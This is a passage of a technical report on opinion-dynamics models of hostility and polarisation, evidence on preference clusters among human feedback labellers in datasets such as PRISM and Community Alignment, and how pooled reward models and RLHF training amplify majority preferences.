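When the two people start on opposite sides, hostility under the opposing rule produces the same result as ignoring each other, because each person's opinion is already the opposite of the other's. A researcher who saw only their final opinions could not tell whether the two were hostile or had never spoken. When they start on the same side, hostility makes both less favourable under the opposing rule, whereas under the repelling rule the first person becomes more favourable and the second less so.

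Under the opposing rule, the two people in the example remain split even if they are completely open to influence and have no attachment to their first opinions. They stay at ±1 on topic 1, and the link between the topics gradually moves them to ±1 on topic 2 as well. Under the repelling rule, opinions grow without limit once openness exceeds about 0.71.

The extra division on topic 2 would make people's choices in feedback more consistent. If each person's reward gap were ten times their opinion, the first person would choose the answer favouring their side on topic 2 about 97% of the time, up from 78% with positive influence.

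### How opinions can emerge from neutrality

The models above need some initial difference of opinion, and the size of the final split depends on it. Bizyaeva, Franci and Leonard (2023), in *Multi-topic belief formation through bifurcations over signed social networks*, propose a model in which people who start close to neutral on every topic can form strong opinions. Without any built-in bias, person i's opinion on topic p, written z_ip, changes according to

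dz_ip/dt = −d z_ip + u [S₁(k₁ z_ip + k₂ Σ_k a_ik z_kp) + Σ_q S₂(k₃ c_pq z_iq + k₄ c_pq Σ_k a_ik z_kq)]

The first term pulls the opinion back to neutral, with resistance d. The other terms push it away from neutral, and u is the person's attention to them. The tie a_ik from person i to person k and the link c_pq between topics p and q can each be +1, −1 or 0. The sums leave out person i and topic p. The functions S₁ and S₂ level off for large inputs, so influence can't drive opinions to infinity.

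k₁ to k₄ are the strengths of four pressures on a person's opinion. When someone decides whether to support higher taxes on the wealthy, their existing opinion on taxes reinforces itself (k₁), and their friends' opinions on taxes also influence them (k₂). If they see taxes and immigration as linked, they are also influenced by their own opinion on immigration (k₃) and their friends' opinions on it (k₄).

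When u is small, everyone returns to neutral after a small disturbance. Neutrality stops being stable when attention exceeds a threshold:

u* = d / (k₁ + k₂ e_P + k₃ e_T + k₄ e_P e_T)

Here e_P is an eigenvalue of the table of ties between people, and e_T is an eigenvalue of the table of links between topics. An eigenvalue measures how strongly a network amplifies a given pattern of opinion. If all ties and links are mutual, the relevant pair is the one that makes the denominator largest. The pattern for that pair is the one that starts to grow.

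Suppose two people dislike each other and two topics support each other. Set d to 1 and all four strengths to 0.1. The relevant eigenvalues are both 1, so the threshold is 1/0.4 = 2.5. With u = 2, small opinions fade. With u = 3 and the functions that Bizyaeva and colleagues use in their simulations, one person settles near +2.6 on both topics and the other near −2.6. The reverse outcome is equally stable, and tiny initial differences determine which occurs. If the two people were friends, the threshold and the size of their opinions would be the same, but they would be on the same side. As with the opposing rule, a balanced pattern of hostility determines which people end up on the same side.

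Bizyaeva and colleagues simulated a larger case with 11 people and five topics. Both networks were balanced, with camps of four and seven people and groups of two and three topics. Opinions started out random, and attention was just above the threshold. One camp came to favour the two topics and reject the three, while the other did the opposite. The two camps are preference clusters in this report's sense, although no one started with a settled ideology. The researchers built the groups of topics into the simulation, so it can't explain why people come to see certain topics as belonging together.

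Opinions can also keep oscillating. Oscillation cannot begin at the threshold if all ties between people and links between topics are mutual, but it can if some run in only one direction or have different signs in each direction. In one set of simulations with five people and three topics, opinions on the same two networks settled when all four strengths were equal and kept oscillating when k₄ was much larger than the others. In another, four people formed two balanced camps, and the links between topics made opinions oscillate. The camps changed their minds in opposite phase, so they disagreed almost all the time.

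Labellers from two such camps would still split into the same two groups if a company asked them again, but each group might now prefer the answers it had previously rejected. The company would not detect this by checking only whether the same people still agreed with each other, so it would also need to check whether their choices had changed.

The analysis assumes that everyone links the topics in the same way, sees others' opinions accurately and responds to the four pressures with the same strength. Bizyaeva and colleagues argue that small departures from these assumptions don't change the results near the threshold. They don't show what happens when camps disagree about which topics belong together, as in the earlier example of people who drew opposite conclusions from their city's growth.

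### What hostile groups learn, and who gains influence

Political scientists use the term affective polarisation for dislike between political groups, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), in *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, study its effect on two groups whose members may also follow a news source. In their model, people give positive weight to the source and to their own group's opinions, and negative weight to the other group's opinions. The absolute values of these weights add up to 1, so the model is a version of the opposing rule.

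Without a news source, the members of each group come to agree with one another, and the two groups end at opposite opinions. With an accurate source, hostility stops both groups from learning the truth, but they don't necessarily end up opposed. Suppose the truth is 1, and everyone gives a weight of 0.6 to their own group, −0.2 to the other and 0.2 to the source. If both groups end at opinion m, then m = 0.6m − 0.2m + 0.2, so m = 1/3. With a weight of +0.2 on the other group, both would reach 1. The groups agree in both cases, but hostile groups miss the truth because each treats the other's correct opinions as evidence against it.

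If biased sources report a value of 1.5 to both groups, the hostile groups end at 0.5, which is closer to the truth than the 0.33 they reached with accurate news. If one source reports 1.5 and the other 0.5, the groups end at about +0.83 and −0.17. Without hostility, they would end at about 1.17 and 0.83. In the model, giving better information to only one group can backfire, because it moves that group closer to the truth but pushes the other away.

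These results depend on the choice of zero because the opposing rule does. Della Lena and colleagues offer one justification for the rule: people believe that whatever benefits the other group must harm their own, so when an opponent calls a policy beneficial, they conclude that it would hurt them. This explains why people might put a negative weight on an opponent's opinion about who gains from a tariff. It is less convincing for a factual estimate such as next year's sea-ice cover, where an opponent's estimate of a small decline gives no obvious reason to expect an increase.

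Luan and colleagues use the repelling rule to study how people's influence changes over a series of discussions. The people in their model hold opinions on several linked topics and may disagree about the links. After each discussion, each person adjusts the weight they give their own opinion to match how much they influenced the outcome, a process known as DeGroot–Friedkin dynamics.

If everyone's logic matrix gives the topics the same long-run importance, and hostility is mild enough to keep the discussions stable, the links between topics don't affect anyone's final share of influence. A person's share, x_i, depends only on their centrality r_i, which measures their position in the signed network. The shares satisfy x_i(1 − x_i) = κ r_i, where κ is the same for everyone and makes the shares add up to 1. In a group of three with centralities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the shares are about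 0.69, 0.17 and 0.14. If anyone's centrality is at least 0.5, that person eventually gains all the influence, unless someone else starts with all of it.

Under the conditions for these results, each discussion also ends in agreement, so a network with negative ties need not produce camps. But the conditions can fail in networks that look similar. In a four-person example from the same paper, everyone has positive centrality, yet opinions can grow by about 22% a round when one person trusts only themselves.

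### Whether people move away from those they dislike

These models assume that negative influence exists. Zhou and colleagues describe the Friedkin–Johnsen model as the only model of opinion dynamics that a sustained series of experiments on people has confirmed. Their description applies to the original model, however, and the experiments don't by themselves justify adding negative weights.

Della Lena and colleagues point to an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues (2018), in which liberals and conservatives in the United States interpreted NASA data showing a clear decline in Arctic sea ice. Liberals forecast a further decline, while conservatives took a recent rebound as a sign of an increase. The participants then exchanged views in networks resembling a social media platform. The division persisted when the platform displayed the logos of the political parties, but without the logos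 the two sides converged and both reached 90% accuracy.

The experiment shows that political cues can block positive influence. It is weaker evidence for negative influence, because the participants who saw logos kept their original views, as they would have if they had ignored the other side. The two-person example shows that ignoring opponents and opposing them can lead to the same final opinions.

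Takács, Flache and Mäs tested negative influence more directly in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016). In one experiment they controlled which opinions participants saw, and in another participants exchanged opinions with one another. People moved towards others' opinions, and moved further when they started further apart. Neither a large difference of opinion nor dislike of the other person made them move away. This counts against both the opposing and repelling rules, at least for such short encounters.

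A field experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018) also supports the idea. The researchers paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted messages from the other side of politics. Republicans who did so became more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The messages came from politicians, media organisations and other prominent sources, so the result may be weak evidence of how people react to a disliked neighbour. By contrast, when Levy (2021) encouraged Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, their hostility towards the opposing party fell, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

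Other findings that appear to support negative influence have simpler explanations. Della Lena and colleagues cite work in which the same disasters raised concern about climate change among liberals and lowered it among conservatives, widening the gap between them by 11–17%. But both groups were responding to an event, and the finding doesn't show that they were reacting against each other's opinions. They also cite an analysis of Twitter after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, which found two clusters, with supportive messages within each and negative messages between them. This pattern is close to structural balance, but people may have been hostile because they already disagreed about abortion.

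On this evidence, negative influence is possible, particularly when messages come from prominent political opponents, but it is not a general response to dislike. In a model, a weight of zero between opponents is often a safer starting point than a negative weight. As the table shows, a zero weight can still leave two camps divided on linked topics, although it doesn't cause people on the same side to split.

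### Routes into feedback data

Negative influence could make labellers' views more extreme, or more strongly correlated across topics, before they start work. Feedback collected at a single point in time cannot show whether hostility was the cause, because shared upbringing, choice of news and indifference to the other side could all produce the same feedback.

Negative influence could also act while someone is judging an answer. A labeller who would otherwise accept an argument for a carbon tax might reject it because the answer quotes a politician they dislike. The recorded rejection would then overstate disagreement about the tax, since it would partly reflect dislike of the politician. Unlike in the models above, the labeller's opinion of the tax may not have changed.

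None of the studies in this section measured either effect in judgements of AI answers. A company could test for the second by showing labellers the same pair of answers, one containing a statement attributed at random to a politician from the labeller's own party, to one from the other party or to nobody. If labellers preferred that answer less often with the opposing politician's name than with no name, they would be reacting against the source rather than ignoring it.

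Testing for the first effect would take longer. Researchers would need to record people's choices on several topics, show some of them the views of people they dislike, and then ask everyone again. They should include participants who already agree with the people they dislike, because these participants would change their answers if they were moving away from those people but not if they were ignoring them. Asking about a linked topic that the views shown don't mention would reveal whether the reaction spreads.

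## What clusters appear in real feedback data

Whether labellers' opposed opinions show up as preference clusters in feedback records depends on which answers they compare, how many judgements each labeller gives and how consistently they judge. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) points out that public datasets have often left out who made each choice. Two large datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include this information.

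### Testing for clusters

A common test is to fit a model with one group of people, then models with two or more, and compare how well each predicts held-out judgements. The judgements must be held out because adding groups almost always improves a model's match to the data used to fit it.

Suppose half of a population chooses the left-leaning answer 75% of the time on every topic, and the other half does so 25% of the time. A one-group model predicts each choice with 50% accuracy. A two-group model can use someone's answer on one topic to infer their likely group, so it predicts their answer on another topic correctly 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Its accuracy rises towards 75% with more of their answers.

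Beating the one-group model does not prove that there are two groups, however. Imagine a second population in which people's chances of choosing the left-leaning answer are spread evenly from about 7% to about 93%. It has no separate groups, yet on any two topics it produces the same table of answers as the divided population:

| | Left-leaning on topic 2 | Right-leaning on topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
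| Left-leaning on topic 1 | 31% | 19% |
| Right-leaning on topic 1 | 19% | 31% |

The correlation between the topics is 0.25 in both cases. Correlated answers show that topics are linked, but they can come from people spread along a single scale as easily as from two camps.

More answers per person would distinguish the two cases. If everyone answered 20 questions, the divided population would form two peaks, near 5 and 15 left-leaning answers, and only about 10% of people would give between 8 and 12. The evenly spread population would have no peaks, and about 27% of people would fall in that range. With a short questionnaire, though, the two peaks can merge into one. Chance variation widens both groups, and two bell-shaped groups of equal size and width form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

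Predictive accuracy may also fail to show how many groups there are. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026), a study of film ratings, compares a model fixed at two clusters with one that estimates the number from the data. For a typical person, both models assigned a probability of about 0.7 to the correct answer on a held-out preference. The flexible model clearly supported two clusters, while the evidence from models with a fixed number was more ambiguous.

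Chhan and colleagues look for minorities by measuring how labellers' votes vary together. The leading eigenvector of the resulting table gives each labeller a weight. In theory, labellers who vote at random get weights near zero and labellers who consistently vote against the majority get negative weights, so the method can distinguish a minority from careless labellers. The team demonstrated it on simulated crowds judging robot movements, which leaves open how well it would work on real feedback.

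The remaining test is whether clusters are stable over time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a small check in which ten participants chose again between the same pairs of answers three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. Consistency was low where they had first called one answer only slightly better, so the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". A sample of ten can reveal unreliable judgements but is far too small to show whether clusters persist.

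### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM contains judgements from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built in 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and wrote a few sentences on how they wanted AI to behave. They then held conversations about their values, something controversial or any subject they liked. For each opening request, they rated answers from up to four of 21 language models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. They continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two more of its answers at each turn. They produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

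The sample is unusually broad, although it still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people. A bigger obstacle to finding clusters is that participants wrote their own requests, so two people seldom judged the same answers. If one person likes a cautious answer about immigration and another dislikes one about diets, they may differ in taste or just be reacting to different subjects.

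Meta's Community Alignment dataset began with a survey that gave many people the same choices (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totalling 15,000 people. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. One was a language model's default answer, and the researchers prepared the other three to include a balanced answer and one for each end of a value dimension.

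They focused on two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. Choosing an answer at one end of a dimension scored 0, an answer at the other end scored 1, and a balanced answer scored 0.5. A person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices. Scores varied widely within every country, but the overall distribution had a single peak near "balanced", so people did not split into two camps.

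Some of this variety is probably due to chance. These dimensions supplied 70% of the requests, so if they were equally common, a participant would have seen about seven requests on each. Someone choosing at random among the three prepared answers would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Repeating the survey with the same people would show how much of the remaining spread reflects lasting differences.

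The published Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, collected separately in the same five countries. People again chose the best of four answers, but this time a language model wrote the answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that such a choice does not show how people would rank the three answers they rejected, whereas PRISM's ratings do. Community Alignment's advantage is that its judgments overlap, with at least ten people judging each of more than 2,500 sets of answers.

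### How similar answers hide differences

People's choices reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ in the relevant way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users want an answer that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one. If the reward gap between the religious and secular answers is +2 for the first group and −2 for the second, the groups will usually make opposite choices. If both answers are secular, both groups may choose whichever is kinder or clearer, and the records would then show agreement between people who disagree about religion.

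To find out how often this happens, the researchers put the survey's requests to 21 language models. They used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced one that people had seen. When tested on the answers prepared for the survey, whose values were already known, GPT-4o was correct 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. When answering in English, all 21 models leaned almost exclusively towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region that the models covered.

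The difference in spread is partly due to how the scores were measured. Each model's score was an average over all the requests, while each person's was based on only a few, so chance would spread people's scores more widely. But chance cannot explain why the models all leaned in the same direction while people centred on "balanced".

Companies often collect feedback by drawing several answers independently from one model. When the researchers drew sets of four answers this way, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one expressing survival values. The figures rose to 60% and 53% when they asked the model for all four answers at once and told it to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any particular values. They call this second method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely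 to appear in the same set.

The varied answers also helped with training. The team used four methods to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions. All four worked poorly when the training data used PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 models, and all improved substantially with varied answers from just one model. A developer may therefore learn little about people's values from PRISM, even if its participants' values differ.

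However, people's choices between clearly different answers may overstate how much they disagree about the answers they usually see. The values being contrasted also depend on the model that writes the answers. It might produce a religious and a secular answer when the more important disagreement is about whether to give advice at all.

### Fitting personal and group preferences

If labellers formed strong clusters, knowing someone's past choices should help predict their next one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by splitting each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

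r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · (v + v_u)

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent request x and answer y. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The list v contains weights common to everyone, and v_u contains adjustments for person u. Adjustments can be positive or negative, so one person can reward a feature that another penalises. Members of a cluster would have similar adjustments.

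On English-language data from 200 Community Alignment labellers, the existing reward model correctly predicted 64% of held-out choices. The fitted model predicted about 67%, but removing its personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The adjustments also did not help in a separate test of people who had supplied at least 200 comparisons. Learning adjustments for new people from only five comparisons each lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The adjustments gave no reliable gain on PRISM either, which has 1,029 people and far fewer comparisons from each.

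To check that the method could find a division if one existed, the team planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data. They replaced part of the difference between each pair of answers with an artificial signal that one group liked and the other disliked. In one test, personal weights predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single set of weights shared by everyone. Each person had therefore provided enough data for the method to detect a strong, consistent division.

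Real divisions might be harder to find than the artificial signal, which affected every comparison. A disagreement about abortion would affect only the few conversations where abortion came up. A model that assigned people to two groups would also have fewer quantities to estimate than one that fits each person separately, so it might detect weaker patterns. Eldagla and colleagues therefore present their result as a limit on what their method could recover, not as proof that people have no individual preferences.

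The team also found an error in code released with an earlier method. The code had formatted chosen answers as ordinary text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer from the punctuation alone, without learning anyone's preferences. After the team corrected this, held-out accuracy dropped from about 98% to 59%.

A test with people gave a similar result. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another also used a profile learned for each person. Participants preferred the opening answer from the individually tailored model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, a standard model 22.0%, and a model given a written description of the user 17.7%. After longer conversations, they rated the tailored model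 an average of only 1.5 points higher than the pooled model on a 100-point scale.

Most of the benefit therefore came from preferences that participants shared. For example, they tended to prefer longer answers, and each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. But a pooled model can also adapt to the kinds of request that different people make. If religious users ask more questions about scripture and reward a certain style of answer, the model can learn to use that style for those questions without knowing who is asking. The small advantage of individual tailoring therefore does not rule out such clusters.

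*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that reward models fitted to groups of workers matched those groups better, but describes the work as preliminary. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people explained choices between chatbot answers, and a list of 21 types of preference covered more than 90% of their reasons. The same types were useful across topics. People could weigh these reasons differently without forming separate groups.

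Some apparent evidence about PRISM participants comes from a language model simulating them. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses about 110,000 preferences that GPT-4o produced while role-playing PRISM participants. Kirk's team tested this kind of substitute by showing GPT-4o a person's profile and actual conversations. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite of the four models 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Clusters among simulated participants could easily reflect a language model's assumptions about what people with certain traits like.

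### Disagreement without a settled preference

When people with no opinion are asked to choose, their choices are still recorded as feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether feedback expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. People may also form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the question's wording or whatever comes to mind.

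The researchers compared the ratings that individual PRISM participants gave to nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then examined 44 cases chosen because the same participant had rated exactly the same exchange differently. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Because of how they were chosen, these cases don't show how common such differences are.

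In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests are. When the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Inconsistent raters also tended to judge requests less harshly. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but some of those verdicts might have changed if the team had removed as many raters at random, because a few votes can change a close majority. The scale may exaggerate the link between consistency and strictness, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

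A clustering program could divide raters into a strict group and a lenient group. The lenient group might look tolerant but consist partly of people who answer erratically. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency, so a company could not easily remove it by screening raters in advance.

People aren't fully consistent even within a single session. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants both to rate and to rank the four models, both methods gave the same favourite 69% of the time. Broader wishes seem more durable. When returning participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easier for people to agree with their earlier statement than to repeat a judgement without seeing it, and someone can consistently want "honest"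 answers while changing their mind about which answer is more honest.

Working conditions could produce temporary clusters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that tired or distressed labellers may prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. In their model, if 20% of judgements come from such labellers, and their state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one kind of answer, the overall rate of choosing it rises by three points. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions would not remove the shift.

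If labellers share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material, their choices might all change in the same way. They would then form a cluster in the data, but it could disappear after a holiday or a change of task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happens when labellers compare answers. They propose checking whether choices drift during a shift or change soon after exposure to distressing requests, which would require timestamps and, ideally, a record of who made each choice.

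People can also make different choices without objecting to each other's. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 requests about local life. Three people saw each request and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of the requests, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, which some people would give as 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others as 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Two labellers forced to pick one date might appear opposed even though each would accept the other's choice.

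The 79% figure is weaker evidence that people were judging from distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each judgement had been an independent random draw at that rate, about 80% of requests would have had more than one answer with majority support. The result is still a reason for caution about forced choices, because labellers might have been happy to receive many of the answers they reject in ordinary feedback.

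### How far the evidence reaches

There is strong evidence of variety, even after allowing for chance and inconsistency. People in all five countries chose answers with a wider range of values than the models usually offered, and PRISM participants' broad wishes seem to have changed little in two years. The evidence for clusters is much weaker. Zhang's survey found one peak, and neither Eldagla's analysis nor Kirk's experiment found much benefit from modelling people individually. These results make a strong division across most everyday requests unlikely, but all three studies could have missed a division limited to a few political or religious topics.

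Evidence for opposed clusters that persist across topics is weaker still. When Zhang's participants were charted on two value dimensions, each country had a substantial number of people in all four quadrants. This counts against a simple split into two camps, which would have concentrated the scores in two opposite corners. However, the dimensions describe two separate patterns in the World Values Survey, so they may be a poor place to look for opinions that go together.

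Public opinion can be sharply divided on questions that feedback datasets rarely cover, and feedback about only recipes and travel would not reveal these divisions. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups), and 48% preferred equal treatment. Support was 73% among Malays, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

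A direct test would ask the same people to choose among deliberately varied answers on several contested topics, including some on which the same people would be expected to side together and some on which they would not. Researchers could group people by their choices on half of the topics and test whether those groups predicted choices on the other half better than a single left–right scale did. They could then repeat the exercise months later with new wording. The 530 people who took part in both PRISM studies would be a useful starting point, since their earlier ratings are already linked to their later ones.

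## What a single reward model does with divided feedback

A single reward model fitted to all labellers gives each answer one score, whether or not the labellers form clusters. Fitting the model therefore settles disagreements as well as averaging out mistakes, even if nobody chose the rule for settling them. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call the usual procedure an opaque way of combining preferences. They recommend studying it with social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

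### One reward gap for two groups

In the invented 60/40 case, the reward gap between answers A and B is +2 for 60% of people and −6 for the other 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone in the majority chooses A 88% of the time and someone in the minority does so 0.25% of the time. The developer is equally likely to ask anyone, so the share of records favouring A is the weighted mean of these probabilities:

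s = 0.6 × 0.8808 + 0.4 × 0.0025 = 0.529

The reward model has a single gap, g, with which to explain the records. Writing σ(g) for 1/(1 + exp(−g)), the average log-probability of the recorded choices is

s log σ(g) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this expression with respect to g is s − σ(g). The fit is therefore best when σ(g) = s, which means that the predicted share equals the recorded one. Solving for g gives the log-odds of the share:

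g = log(s / (1 − s)) = log(0.529 / 0.471) = 0.12

If every person had a gap of 0.12, the developer would collect the same records and fit the same reward, even though those people would be nearly indifferent and nobody in the 60/40 case is. The developer therefore can't tell from the reward that people are divided.

The records also don't show the difference between a divided population and a nearly indifferent one if each person judges the pair only once. If everyone judged it twice, without remembering their first choice, 87% of the divided population would choose the same answer again, compared with 50% of the nearly indifferent one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes similar proofs that one comparison per person cannot distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong, opposed preferences, but that two can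 be enough under certain conditions.

The pooled gap is also a poor guide to how much people like each answer on average. In the 60/40 case, the average of people's own gaps is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, which favours B, while the pooled gap favours A. In the nearly indifferent population, the average gap is +0.12, so the same records can come from populations whose average gaps have opposite signs. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) explains that, in general, single comparisons reveal the average probability of choosing an answer, not the average reward gap, and the two can favour different answers.

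*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of the harm this could do. A company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but greatly harms those who need the money. To weigh these effects, a developer would need evidence of their size, which the Bradley–Terry gaps alone do not provide.

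The pooled gap also doesn't depend only on how many people prefer A or B. Suppose the majority's gap were +1.5 instead of +2. Sixty per cent of people would still prefer A, but they would choose it only 82% of the time. A's share of the records would fall to 49%, so B would receive the higher reward. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one in pooled data if its members answer more consistently. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent raters were also stricter. If the same were true of comparisons, strict labellers would have disproportionate influence.

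A probability of 53% is exactly right as a forecast of the next vote, but the corresponding gap of 0.12 can also mean that everyone finds one answer very slightly better. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

Developers often remove even this trace by collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. If three people from the 60/40 population voted on each pair, A would win the majority 54% of the time. With 1,001 people, A would win about 97% of the time, and the fitted gap would rise from 0.12 to about 3.4. The reward model would then represent a closely divided population as one that strongly prefers A.

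### How training enlarges a small lead

For two answers, the training objective has an exact solution. If q is the reference model's probability of giving A and π is the trained model's, the best π satisfies

log(π / (1 − π)) = log(q / (1 − q)) + g/β

Training adds g/β to the model's starting log-odds. Halving β therefore has the same effect as doubling every reward gap, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) expresses the result in terms of recorded shares. With a neutral reference model, which gives A and B equal probability, the trained model's odds of giving A are the recorded odds raised to the power 1/β. In the 60/40 case the recorded odds are 1.125 to 1. The trained model's odds are about 3.3 to 1 at β = 0.1, where the exponent is 10, and about 365 to 1 at β = 0.02, where it is 50.

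| Reference model's probability of A | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.1 | Trained, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 79% |
| 50% | 53% | 76.5% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

With a neutral reference model and β = 1, the trained model reproduces the shares in the records. At β = 0.02, it almost never gives the answer that 40% of people strongly prefer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* concludes that RLHF "vastly overrepresents the majority preference" when people's preferences conflict. This is a majority of recorded choices, which need not be a majority of people, as the example with a gap of +1.5 showed.

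Amplifying a small lead for A helps when the labellers who chose B made a mistake, as in the question about the president of South Africa, but it suppresses one side's view when A and B are two answers about abortion. The reward gap is 0.12 in both cases, so the training procedure cannot use the reward to distinguish them.

### Preference collapse

The top and bottom rows of the table show another way to lose a minority's view. When the reference model is lopsided, the trained model stays lopsided at β = 1, although the records are close to even. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that it can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the penalty keeps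 the trained model close to a reference model that has not learned from those preferences. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with related measures of distance does not remove the problem.

The term has since taken on a looser meaning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses it for training without any penalty, where the model gives only the highest-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues also discuss that case, with an example in which 51% of labellers prefer one answer and the trained model never gives the other. The two problems need different fixes, because a larger β helps when the penalty is too weak but worsens the imbalance when the reference model causes it.

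To see how lopsided reference models are, Xiao's team generated pairs of answers with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Given that the reference model produced one of the two answers, the probability that it was a particular one was very often close to 0 or 1. The reward model's probabilities were more even. Length may explain part of this, because a text's probability is the product of one factor for each word or piece of a word, so a longer text usually has a much lower probability.

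A model can express one view in millions of wordings, each of them improbable, and the probability of the view is their sum. One text can therefore be a million times more probable than another even if the model is evenly balanced between the opinions they express, so the measurement is less alarming than it looks. Santurkar and others, cited by Xiao and colleagues, provide stronger evidence of imbalance. They found that language models often gave the dominant opinion on a survey question a probability above 99%. This does not establish whether the cause was a small β, a lopsided reference model or something else.

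Xiao's team proposes a correction called preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. Training then maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y|x), which makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)). With two answers, the trained model gives A with probability σ(g), which is A's share in the records, regardless of the reference model.

In its pure form, the method stopped OPT-1.3B from producing natural text. Its perplexity, which is generally lower for better text, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary training. The team therefore applied the bonus only to texts to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest. The mismatch between the trained model's choices and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to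 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Much of the mismatch remained, since a model that always gave the same one of two equally rewarded answers would score 0.69 on that pair. Llama's answers also became more than twice as long.

Even a perfect version would match the pooled reward, so in the 60/40 case it would give A 53% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. It would also treat each text separately, so having more good wordings would make a view appear more often. If A had three equally good wordings and B had one, each with the same reward as before, the trained model would express A's view 77% of the time.

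### Three or more answers

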